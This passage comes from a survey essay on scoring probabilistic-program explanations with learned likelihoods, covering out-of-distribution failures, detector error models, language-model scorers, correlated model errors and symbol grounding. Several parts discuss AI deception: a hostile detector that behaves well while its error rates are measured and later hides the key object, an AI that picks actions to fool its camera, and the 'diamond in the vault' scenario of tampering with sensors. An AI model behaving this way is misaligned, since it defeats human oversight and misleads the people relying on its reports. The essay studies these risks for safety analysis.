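Such systems often return a best fit without a posterior. *PCM-NeRF* (2026) gives each camera position a learned uncertainty, but says that averaging the image over all likely positions takes too much computation during training. Instead, the uncertainty controls how quickly training adjusts each position.

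*Differentiable Inverse Graphics for Zero-shot Scene Reconstruction and Robot Grasping* (2026) describes a system that infers an object's shape, pose, material and lighting from a single image. Each of these has a physical definition, and the renderer follows the physics of image formation. However, the system first detects and segments the objects, so it cannot fit any object that this step misses. *Integrating Learned Priors through Prior-Space Reparameterization for Physically Based Inverse Rendering* (2026) cites a more opaque system, DiffusionRenderer (2025), which uses video diffusion models both to render scenes and to recover their properties from images.

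### How learned scores fail

A deep generative model can supply the entire image probability without a separate renderer. One type, the normalizing flow, turns random noise into an image through a series of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, a system can calculate the exact density of any image under the flow.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured the bits per dimension it gave to new images. Fewer bits mean a higher density. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464, while photographs of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the house numbers needed about 3,300 fewer bits per image, even though the flow had not been trained on any. Two other types of generative model, variational autoencoders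 and PixelCNNs, showed the same pattern.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to a mismatch between the images a model would typically generate and those with the highest density. For example, among lists of 3,072 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the list with the highest density is all zeros. Its density is e^1,536 times that of a typical list, but nobody would ever draw anything close to it.

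*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) develops the point for simple images, which vary in fewer ways. If a model gives 1% of its probability to a cluster of simple images and 99% to a cluster of complex ones, but the simple cluster is a thousand times thinner in one direction, the density at the centre of the simple cluster is about ten times higher. Kamkari and colleagues observed the problem in diffusion models as well as flows.

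These accounts explain how the result is possible, but not why a network scores particular images highly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn to predict pixels from their neighbours, which works almost as well on unfamiliar images. They also discuss a proposal by Ren and colleagues that background pixels dominate the likelihood. This would be much the same weakness as in the pixel calculation, where lighting outweighed the object. Training flows on high-level image features improved the results but added another learned component.

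Better models don't necessarily solve the problem. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained flows usually recognised unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found no strong link between a generative model's quality and its ability to recognise unfamiliar images, and reported that even a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent design, can fail badly. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several corrections proposed since 2019 but still treats the problem as a limit on likelihood-based detection.

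*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) restores the expected order by distorting images more if they differ from a stored set of familiar ones. This worked even when the flow received only noise instead of the original image, which suggests that the comparison with the stored images accounts for much of the effect.

These results are less damaging to a likelihood check than they seem, because they compare one model's scores for different images, while a posterior depends on the scores of different explanations for the same image. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a flow on house numbers. It scored new house-number images at 2.057 bits per dimension, compared with 2.389 for the flow trained on CIFAR-10. A system choosing between the two flows for these images would favor the house-number flow by about 1,020 bits per image on average.

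The danger is greater when the program's hypotheses don't include the right explanation. If the shelf holds a plain white bowl and the program can only propose cans and boxes, it must divide the posterior between them. Low evidence might reveal that neither fits, but not if a learned likelihood gives the bowl a higher density than any real can or box, which could happen.

Small changes to an image can also mislead a learned score. A perceptual similarity metric compares two pictures by their features in a trained network, much as Picture's feature line does. Bloomfield and Rushby report that changes too small for a person to notice can drastically alter an image classifier's output, and that small stickers can make a network misread a traffic sign. Features taken from such a classifier probably have similar weaknesses. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, methods that guarantee resistance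 to such changes have worked only for relatively simple systems.

### A detector's reports as the data

The score can be fully readable if an ordinary neural detector processes the images and the generative model scores the detector's reports instead of the pixels. Suppose the detector reports a box in 70% of frames when a box is present and in 10% when none is, and it reports a box in two of three frames. The likelihood of these reports is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 with a box and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 without one, so with equal priors the probability of a box is 0.94. If the false alarm rate were 40%, the same reports would give a probability of only 0.60.

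*MetaCOG* (Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues, 2021) infers these error rates together with the objects, without labelled images. For each category, the model has a rate of false alarms per frame and a probability of missing an object in view. The assumption that objects stay in place and cannot overlap makes this possible. If a chair is detected from one angle but not from others that should include it, the detection was probably a false alarm. The method also requires the camera's path.

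Berke and colleagues tested the method on 50 simulated rooms with 20 frames each, after fitting the error rates on another 50. They also ran the model with default error rates that it couldn't update. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting detections.

| Detector | Detector alone | MetaCOG, default rates | MetaCOG, fitted rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
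| DETR | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The model improved on all three detectors when its rates were fitted, but it made Faster R-CNN's results worse with the default rates, so a readable score can do harm if its numbers are wrong. The rooms were computer-generated, with one 3D model for each kind of object, and Berke and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

The model also assumes that false alarms are independent from frame to frame. A detector that mistakes a particular can for a box may do so from every angle. In the shelf example, 20 such reports would favour a box by 7²⁰ (about 8 × 10¹⁶) to one, although they all result from the same mistake. MetaCOG cannot detect a consistent error because it looks exactly like a stationary object.

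A hostile detector is a more serious problem. The correction for a bad proposer works only if the network can't alter the data, and here the network produces the data. The detector could report accurately while the system is estimating its error rates, then later omit the one object that matters. A single miss rate for each category can't represent this kind of selective failure.

Even so, a model of persistent objects addresses a weakness of detectors. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a 2018 collision in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking with a bicycle. Over more than four seconds, the car's sensors classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and its tracker never established where she was heading. A model that attributed all these classifications to one object might have done better, but MetaCOG couldn't have handled this case because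 it assumes that objects don't move.

### When a learned score still helps

A network used in the score can be easier to check than the network that makes the guesses, because its task can be narrower. SurfEMB's networks estimate which point on an object a pixel shows, and testers can check those estimates on rendered images, where they know the correct point. If a component makes no errors on 10,000 independent test images, its error rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to images like the test images, and an adversary can choose different ones.

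The handwritten parts can also limit the network's influence. In 3DNEL, only rendered points within the radius r of an observed point can add to its score, so the network can't raise the score for surfaces that the depth camera's measurements contradict. The network has much more influence when two explanations have the same shape, as with the two cans.

Freezing the scoring network before training the proposer prevents joint training from moving the score towards the guesses. Zhou and colleagues used SurfEMB's released networks without retraining them. In a separate test, they replaced those networks with embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. On 100 simulated images of a sugar box in a fixed position, the average orientation error was 0.84 degrees. This is an easy test, but it shows that the scoring network can come from a different source than the proposer.

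None of this makes the score readable, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain why the difficulty is hard to avoid. They favour designs in which a simpler component, or guard, checks what an AI system does. A guard that keeps a drone inside a permitted area can use conventional navigation, without any machine learning. But a guard for a self-driving car must locate other road users, which usually requires machine learning. Even handwritten, verified safety rules are of no use if the guard's model of the road is wrong.

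Bloomfield and Rushby recommend layers of protection. Different learned perception systems can handle most situations, while a conventional backup, such as radar-triggered emergency braking, provides firm assurance. Another option is to simplify the task, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track.

In such a design, a likelihood check with a learned score would be one of the learned layers. For the robot arm at the shelf, the backup could be a depth sensor and a rule that stops the arm whenever anything is in its path. The rule wouldn't need to distinguish a can from a box, but it would also stop the arm for harmless objects. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that frequent, crude interventions of this kind may be unacceptable in practice, so they still want learned perception to reduce how often the backup has to act.

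## Whether text can be scored without a language model

When the observation is a sentence, the likelihood is the probability that someone would use those exact words, given what they have seen, want or mean. Suppose the shelf system has no camera and relies on a person who looks and says "looks like a tin of soup up there". The system needs the probability of that sentence if the shelf holds a can, and its probability if the shelf holds a box. These probabilities depend on how people talk, whereas physics supplied the formula for depth readings and gravitational waves.

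A handwritten grammar is the most readable option. A programmer might specify that a person who sees a can says "There is a can on the shelf" with probability 0.7 and "There is a tin on the shelf" with probability 0.3, and write similar rules for boxes. These rules are easy to check, but they give the sentence about soup a probability of zero whether the person saw a can or a box. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, so the posterior is undefined.

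A fallback avoids this, much as 3DP3's outlier term did for stray depth readings. Suppose people depart from the grammar 20% of the time, and the program scores those sentences from a table of letter frequencies that is the same for cans and boxes. For such a sentence, the two likelihoods are equal and the posterior stays at the prior of 0.5. This failure is fairly safe, but the system would get no information from most of what people say. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) gives several reports of tug-of-war matches that all mean one side won against another, yet none contains the word "won" or "against". According to the paper, earlier programs for translating sentences into symbols were brittle because people had either written the rules by hand or trained the programs on narrow domains.

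### Turning sentences into conditions

Wong and colleagues give the translation to a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. They use Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. Codex receives a probabilistic program for the tournament, a few example translations and a new sentence, and writes a line of code. It translates statements into conditions and questions into queries. The program then simulates tournaments, discards those that violate a condition, and answers the query from the rest. After several reports of wins by a player called Josh, the program gave a newcomer called Gabe a 23.9% chance of beating him.

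Each condition is a likelihood that can only be 1 or 0, and a person can read it. But the translation from sentence to condition isn't scored. If Codex swapped the winner and the loser, the program would discard every simulated tournament that agreed with the sentence, and running more simulations wouldn't help. The guarantee for bad proposers doesn't apply, because here the network produces the data that guesses are scored against.

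Vague words are harder to turn into conditions. Players' strengths in the program follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and Codex translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60. Players above that threshold have an average strength of 73, but with a threshold of 70 the average would be 81. Wong and colleagues found Codex's choices of threshold reasonable but acknowledge that they are arbitrary, though a reader can at least see the number and change it.

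They suggest that a later system could treat translations as proposals, score them, and reject the inaccurate ones. Scoring them would require the probability of the sentence given its translation, which is the quantity that was missing in the first place.

Codex can also write the tournament program from an English description. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) extends this approach to situations where the system must first find the relevant background knowledge. People can read the finished program, but the network that wrote it has influenced the prior and the likelihood as well as the guesses.

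### A planner for actions and a language model for words

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model for only one factor of the calculation. Its system, CLIPS, controls a robot that helps a person without being told their goal. In one of the two test settings, the person wants one of four coloured gems, some of them behind doors that only keys of the same colour can open. The robot watches the person move, hears a request such as "Can you pass me the red key?", and has to work out which gem the person wants and which of several red keys would help.

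The generative model assumes that the person picks a goal g and works out a joint plan π for both of them. The person then acts on the plan and sometimes describes part of it aloud. Leaving out factors that don't depend on the goal, the posterior is

p(g, π | actions, words) ∝ p(g, π) × Πₜ p(aₜ | sₜ, π) × p(uₜ | sₜ, π),

where sₜ is the state of the game at step t, aₜ is the person's action and uₜ is what the person says, if anything.

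The prior p(g, π) treats all goals as equally likely. It makes the probability of a move proportional to exp(−β × expected cost), where the expected cost is the cost of reaching the goal after that move, and β measures how reliably the person picks low-cost moves. If β is 1 and two moves have expected costs of 10 and 12, the first is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second. A search algorithm computes the costs from the rules of the game, so people can inspect this factor completely.

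The factor for words has two parts:

p(u | s, π) = Σ p(u | c) × p(c | s, π), summed over every command c.

A command is a symbolic summary of up to three or four planned actions, such as `(handover you me key1) where (iscolor key1 blue)`. Handwritten rules determine which actions are worth mentioning and which combinations are allowed, so a person can read how p(c | s, π) is computed. The only opaque number in the posterior is p(u | c), the probability of the person's exact words given the command. A language model supplies it, given the command and 12 or 18 examples of commands paired with English sentences.

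The explicit structure also let Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find and fix a mistake in the reasoning. If the robot treated its own actions as evidence about the plan, it could infer from its own inactivity that the person's goal required no help. The researchers therefore remove the robot's actions from the evidence and keep the person's.

The published version scores every goal and every permitted command. It has no proposer, so it can't leave out an explanation on its list, and any errors come from the probabilistic model. For larger problems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using language models to propose commands, which would bring back the coverage problem.

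The tests covered 30 problems with gems and 25 in a simulated household, where the goals were tasks such as setting a table. The results table shows the average probability given to the true goal. This average can't reach 1 because some problems leave the goal ambiguous.

| Method | Gems | Household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| CLIPS, instruction only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
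| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested |
| Human participants | 0.67 | not tested |

Guessing randomly among four gems would score 0.25, so the fully readable version, which uses only actions, barely beat chance in that setting. Most of the information about the goal came through the factor that contains the language model. The researchers designed the problems to vary how much the actions and the words revealed, so this result is weak evidence of how people behave in general. GPT-4V, which saw a picture of the final position, often misread the map. It is also an old model, so its score doesn't show what current models can do.

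The planner still mattered. Another baseline used a language model to interpret the instruction without considering the person's plan. In the gem problems, 65% of the help it chose was right, compared with 90% for the instruction-only version of CLIPS and 97% for the full system. The comparison is rough because the baseline used a different language model. In one problem where the planner helps, the person asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both.

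### Small errors in long texts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each from those before it. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log p(u | c) = Σₖ log p(uₖ | u₁, …, uₖ₋₁, c).

Any systematic error adds up in the same way. Suppose the language model's log-probability for each token is 0.05 nats too high given a box on the shelf, and correct given a can. Each token is then about 5% too probable given a box, which would be hard to notice in any one prediction.

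| Length of text | Total bias | Factor by which the odds are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens (a short request) | 0.4 nats | 1.5 |
| 20 tokens | 1 nat | 2.7 |
| 200 tokens (a long paragraph) | 10 nats | 22,000 |
| 1,000 tokens | 50 nats | 5 × 10²¹ |

If a 200-token text should favour a can by 100 to 1, this system favours a box by 220 to 1. An error shared by both explanations would cancel. Errors that vary at random from token to token would mostly cancel too. With a standard deviation of 0.05 nats per token and no bias, the total over 200 tokens would typically be off by 0.7 nats, which changes the odds by a factor of two.

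Dividing the total score by the number of tokens makes the answer less extreme, but it shrinks the real evidence as much as the bias, so the ranking stays wrong. Assuming more pixel noise likewise didn't correct the ranking when the lighting outweighed the object. CLIPS avoids most of the problem because its requests are short.

The wording of the symbolic description may bias the score. The shelf program calls one of its objects `can`, which is also a common first word in requests. If the description contains "can" and the language model tends to repeat words it has just seen, sentences such as "Can you pass me that?" will count slightly in favour of the can. Renaming the object `tin` would change the score without changing the meaning.

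Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report no test with reworded commands, so the size of this effect in CLIPS is unknown. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) describes a related system that translates English statements about people's beliefs into a symbolic language. Its accuracy depended heavily on how closely the symbols followed the structure of the English, even when a grammar restricted the language model's output. Wong and colleagues also cite work by Ullman in which trivial changes to a problem made language models fail, although those models are now several years old.

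A system can reduce its dependence on wording by scoring the sentence under several paraphrases of each description and averaging the probabilities. If one paraphrase in ten inflates the likelihood tenfold and the others are accurate, the average is too high by a factor of only 1.9. If every paraphrase has the same bias, averaging does not reduce it.

The same sentence can also count as weak or strong evidence depending on which language model a programmer picks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions, because their probabilities are more spread out. For the baseline without a plan, they preferred a sharper model that concentrated probability on the intuitively correct commands. OpenAI has since withdrawn the language model used for the gem problems, so nobody can reproduce those results exactly, even though the rest of the program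 is public.

### One language model in every role

Later systems rely more on the language model. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to answer questions about what people in a story believe or want. A language model extracts the events and proposes possible beliefs and goals. It also proposes which beliefs, goals and observations the probabilistic model should initially include. The Bayesian formula is still explicit, but the language model estimates every probability in it, including the conditional probability of each action or remark.

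Across five benchmarks, AutoToM with GPT-4o averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 82.7% for a version whose structure people had specified. Breaking a question into smaller ones evidently improves accuracy, even if the same network answers them all. But on one benchmark's questions about where an object really was, AutoToM scored 93% and GPT-4o alone scored 100%.

The method treats its model as adequate when the answer is certain enough. It adds the answer's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to a penalty of 0.02 for each hidden variable, and stops extending the model once the total falls below 0.693, the entropy of a fair coin toss. In one story, a florist arranges roses without knowing that a monkey has damaged them. The first model gave a probability of 0.50 that she believed the roses were fresh, so the system added her actions and her goal, which raised the probability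 to 0.97. But with two possible answers and two hidden variables, a probability of about 0.65 for either answer is enough to stop, even if that answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) also uses one language model both to generate hypotheses about a person's preferences and to judge how likely each action would be under them. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person build something without knowing the intended design. For each candidate design, a language model predicts what the person would do and rates how well the predictions match what the person did. This rating serves as an approximate likelihood. Because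 a language model does this step instead of the planner CLIPS used, the factor for actions is opaque as well.

As with shared image features, a misreading can pass the check when the same network proposes and scores it. Suppose someone says "The last thing I need is the can", and the language model interprets the can as the final item on a list. It proposes that the person wants the can, then gives the sentence a high probability under that meaning. Drawing more candidates could produce the correct meaning, but the model would still give the sentence a lower probability under it.

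A second language model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared large collections of models and found that pairs of models agreed substantially even on questions both got wrong. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, despite no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using better models may not solve the problem.

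*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 may come from surprises that nobody could have predicted, which make every forecast wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from earlier research, so the gap between people and models is uncertain.

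In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Several language models may therefore be useful for proposing answers, where one good guess is enough, but much less useful for judging each other's answers.

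These studies measured answers to questions, not likelihoods, so they give only a rough idea of the risk. As an illustration, if two language models each misread 5% of sentences, they both misread 0.25% of sentences when their errors are independent, 1.2% when the errors have a correlation of 0.2, and 3.9% when the correlation is 0.77.

### Calibrating the scorer against people

Supporters of a learned score can reply that p(u | c) is a narrow quantity that can be tested with data from people. Researchers could show participants a known situation, ask what they would say, and check whether the resulting posteriors are calibrated.

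Checking reported probabilities against how often the answers are right is practical for short requests. A bias of 0.05 nats per token over eight tokens means that answers reported at 80% are right only 73% of the time. Testers would probably notice this with 200 such requests, since the sampling error is about three percentage points. With 200-token texts, nearly all the answers reported at 80% would be wrong, so a handful would reveal the problem. Testers could then fit a correction and try it on new sentences.

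The results for CLIPS are encouraging but don't amount to this test. Its judgments about the goal had a correlation of 0.93 with the average judgments of 100 participants, compared with 0.85 for the median participant. The 0.93 correlation describes the whole system, including the planner, and a system can correlate highly with people's judgments and still be overconfident. The researchers also wrote the instructions themselves, drawing on earlier observations of how people communicate, so the results don't show how well the language model scores sentences that people choose freely.

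With calibration data, a readable label can also replace the token-by-token score. A language model would label each text "can" or "box", and the generative model would treat the label as a report with known error rates, as MetaCOG did for object detectors. If 90% of texts about cans and 5% of texts about boxes are labelled "can", that label favours a can by 18 to 1, however long the text is. The label doesn't show whether a sentence is confident or hesitant, but using it stops small errors from adding up to 22,000 to 1.

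Either way, the test covers only the kinds of sentences in the sample. An average over thousands of ordinary sentences can hide a bias that affects one dialect or one unusual request. Labels from a hostile language model would be as risky as reports from a hostile detector.

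## Whether the model's symbols mean what their names say

A model can score every picture accurately and still attach the scores to the wrong names. In the handwritten shelf program, someone would have to edit the code to swap the names `can` and `box`. If the program instead uses a learned decoder, a neural network that computes how probable each picture is given the latents, training can swap them without any edit.

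Suppose such a decoder replaces `render` and learns from unlabelled pictures, half of cans and half of boxes. Training adjusts it to make these pictures as probable as possible. It may learn to draw cans for `can` and boxes for `box`, or the other way round, and both fit the pictures equally well. For the blurry image, the first decoder gives likelihoods of 0.02 for `can` and 0.08 for `box`, and the second swaps them. The evidence is 0.05 either way, but the reported probability of a box is 0.8 with the first decoder and 0.2 with the second.

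The earlier diagnostics can't detect this swap. A proposer trained on the program's own pictures learns the swap too, so its weights are even. Calibration tests on simulated pictures also pass, because the program supplies both the pictures and the supposedly correct answers.

Unequal priors penalize a complete swap of the symbols `can` and `box`, but a flexible decoder can still fit the data perfectly with the wrong meanings. Suppose 90% of the pictures show cans and the program fixes the prior for `can` at 0.9. After a complete swap, the model would draw boxes nine times as often as cans, which lowers the log-likelihood by an average of 1.76 nats per clear picture. But the decoder could instead draw only cans for `box`, and for `can` draw cans with probability 8/9 and boxes with probability 1/9. It would then draw cans 0.1 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 90% of the time, which matches the data, yet the system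 would report every real box as a `can` with certainty.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe the same problem in systems where a neural network turns an image into symbols and logical rules turn the symbols into a decision. In their example, a car must stop if `pedestrian` or `red_light` is true, and the system is trained only on whether the car should have stopped. The street can contain a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither. The network has to recognise "neither", but it can map each of the other three situations to any of the three symbol combinations that make the car stop. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings produce perfect driving decisions, but only one gives both symbols their intended meanings.

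A mismatch between a symbol's name and its meaning matters once the rules change. Suppose the network sets `red_light` for both red lights and pedestrians, and never sets `pedestrian`. If a new rule allows the car to drive on in an emergency when no pedestrian is present, the rule will let it drive at pedestrians. A formal proof that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true would still be valid, but it would not show that the car stops for pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues add that people tend to assume names and meanings match by construction, because in ordinary logic programming they do.

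### What observations alone cannot determine

A swap is the simplest case of a general problem. Suppose a model has two latents, the object's position and the lamp's brightness, and the prior for each is an independent standard normal distribution. Call them a and b, and define two new latents:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

The latents u and v are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first converts them back to a and b produces exactly the same pictures with the same probabilities, so no number of unlabelled pictures can show which pair of latents the model is using. If u is named `position`, raising it by 1 moves the object by 0.71 units and also brightens the lamp by 0.71 units.

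Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a model's latents can be redefined in infinitely many ways so that each new latent depends on all the old ones and the distribution of the observations stays the same. This holds whenever the model has at least two latents with independent, continuous priors. The theorem doesn't cover priors in which the latents depend on one another, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result there.

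The theorem allows any decoder, however contrived, so training might still tend to find the natural latents in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods meant to keep the latents separate. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They conclude that learning separate latents requires assumptions about both the model and the data. A handwritten program contains many such assumptions. For example, if the code moves an object sideways by the value of `position`, that latent can't also control the lamp.

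Later research has looked for other information that could replace those assumptions. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews results that use interventions, observations from before and after a change, several views of a scene, or shifts between environments. Many of these methods recover the latents without determining which name belongs to each. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) cites a proof by Squires and colleagues that certain interventions identify the latents only up to scaling and permutation, and that nothing better is possible without further assumptions. Because of the permutation, a system could separate position from brightness perfectly and still have each under the other's name. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) drops some requirements on the interventions, but a recovered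 latent can then also remain mixed with some of the latents that cause it.

### A decoder that ignores its latents

A decoder can also make the symbols meaningless by ignoring them. In the shelf example, it could draw a can half the time and a box half the time, whatever the value of `object`. The likelihood of the blurry image is then 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.05 for both values.

| Decoder | Likelihood for `can` | Likelihood for `box` | Evidence | Reported probability of a box |
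|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Outputs swapped | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Ignores `object` | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

In the last row, every guess gets the same likelihood, so the check doesn't separate good guesses from bad ones, and the posterior equals the prior.

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, explain why training permits this. They use two quantities, both averaged over the data. The rate R is the KL divergence from the network's guesses q(z|x) to the prior p(z), and the distortion D is −log p(x|z) for those guesses. If H is the entropy of the data and I is the information that the guesses carry about the image, then

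H − D ≤ I ≤ R.

The variational autoencoder's objective, −(R + D), can't be higher than −H, but many combinations of R and D add up to H. Suppose half the pictures show cans and half show boxes, and the pictures of each kind have an entropy of h nats. Then H = h + 0.69. If the decoder uses `object`, R is 0.69 and D is h. If it ignores `object`, R is 0 and D is h + 0.69. Both add up to H, so the objective is the same in both cases, and so is the evidence.

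In one experiment by Alemi and colleagues, the data came from a hidden yes-or-no variable that carried 0.5 nats of information. Ordinary training reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly with a rate of only 0.0002 nats. When the same model was trained to reach a rate of 0.5, it learned two clusters that closely matched the two hidden values. On handwritten digits, one model turned an 8 into a 3 because its decoder ignored the latents. Its rate plus distortion (R + D) was 80.6 nats. With a slightly different training setting, the same design preserved the digit's identity and stroke width, and its total was 80.3.

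The risk is greatest with powerful decoders that predict each pixel from earlier ones, because they can model an image well without using the latents. A language model that scores a sentence word by word is a decoder of this kind, and it may predict most words from the ones before them while making little use of the meaning it is supposed to score.

A decoder that ignores `object` is easier to detect than a swap. A tester can hold the picture fixed, change `object`, and see whether the likelihood changes. Setting a target for the rate, or giving it less weight in training, encourages the decoder to use its latents. But a high rate doesn't show what the latents contain, because `object` might carry 0.69 nats about whether the lamp is on rather than about the object.

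### When two situations look the same

Even a decoder with the right meanings can't separate two situations that produce the same observation. Suppose someone holds a photograph of a can in front of the camera while a box stands behind it. Let the prior be 0.5 for a can, 0.49 for a box and 0.01 for a photograph in front of a box. If the photograph is good enough, the picture has the same likelihood under the first and third explanations, so

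p(can | x) / p(photograph | x) = 0.5/0.01 = 50.

The posterior odds between the two equal the prior odds, 50 to 1, and a better proposer, more draws or a more accurate renderer would not change them. With the box ruled out, the photograph has a posterior probability of about 2%.

That is reasonable if photographs are as rare as the prior assumes. But they may be much more common if an AI system chooses its actions according to what the camera will show, since some of those actions could put a photograph in front of it.

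If the program has no latent for photographs, the explanation that the object is a photograph has a prior of zero, so its posterior is also zero, and the system would report a can with certainty. Even a search of the whole model wouldn't find this explanation, so the error doesn't come from the network failing to propose it.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a thought experiment about a similar deception. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. A trained predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera so that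 the video looks just as good.

If the predictor correctly forecasts a reassuring video because someone will tamper with the camera, its internal calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can provide reliable training answers only for cases they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator answers according to what the predictor's internal state implies about the vault. A human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. The two differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better.

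An explicit likelihood doesn't remove this problem. In an appendix to the report, the predictor is a variational autoencoder with latents, a prior and a learned p(x|z), and the authors expect essentially the same difficulties. The Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's.

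The shelf program can go wrong in the same way. If none of its training pictures show a photograph of a can, `can` could mean either "there is a can on the shelf" or "the camera shows something that looks like a can", since both meanings fit all the pictures. Under the second meaning, the system is right to report `can` when it sees a photograph of one, even though people want to know whether there is a can on the shelf.

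Christiano and colleagues also consider starting from a model that people already understand. An optimiser would change the model to predict the video as well as possible, in the hope that familiar variables, such as the diamond's location, keep their meaning. They object that the model that predicts best may discard those variables, or keep them but change what they mean. They consider the second outcome worse if nobody notices.

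They are looking for a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible way it could fail. The thought experiment therefore doesn't show how often real networks learn to predict human beliefs instead of reporting facts. It matters for a likelihood check because a network that does either can predict the sensor data accurately.

### One place to inspect, or the same problem moved

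Supporters of explicit latents can accept all this and still argue that such latents make the problem smaller, because only the connection between `object` and the pictures needs checking. A tester can set `object` to `can`, have the decoder draw a hundred pictures, and look at them, which would expose a swap immediately.

The opposing view is that this moves the problem into the decoder. Writing a separate model by hand for every possible scene isn't practical, because the number of combinations grows too fast. A large system would have to combine smaller models, perhaps one each for an object's shape, texture and behavior. Those smaller models would probably be neural networks. The program would still contain the word `can`, but the networks' weights would determine what it meant.

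Looking at the decoder's pictures is also a weaker test than it seems, because a picture that is rare among its samples can still determine the posterior if no other explanation accounts for it. Suppose that for `can` the decoder draws cans 99.99% of the time and boxes with a small red mark the rest of the time, and that for `box` it never draws the mark. A hundred sample pictures for `can` would contain no marked boxes 99% of the time. When a real marked box appears, its likelihood is small under `can` but zero under `box`, so the system reports a can with certainty.

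A neural decoder doesn't always leave the symbols' meanings open, however. For handwritten digits, one can train ten separate variational autoencoders, one on pictures of each digit, and find which one gives a new picture the highest probability. All ten are opaque, but we know which digit each one stands for because its training pictures were labeled. So the interface does narrow the problem, provided that something other than the likelihood determines what its symbols mean.

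### Geometry and labelled examples as anchors

A fixed renderer ties symbols to their meanings most firmly, though only for the facts it covers. In 3DP3, each object type stands for a particular three-dimensional shape, and training a proposer can't change that. If someone gave the name `can` to the shape of a box, anyone who displayed the shape would see the mistake. Depth data would also usually prevent a photograph of a can from being mistaken for a real one, because a flat sheet doesn't have the shape of a can. But geometry covers only shape and position, so it can't distinguish a full can from an empty one, or a can of soup from a can of paint. A neural renderer ties symbols to shapes much less firmly.

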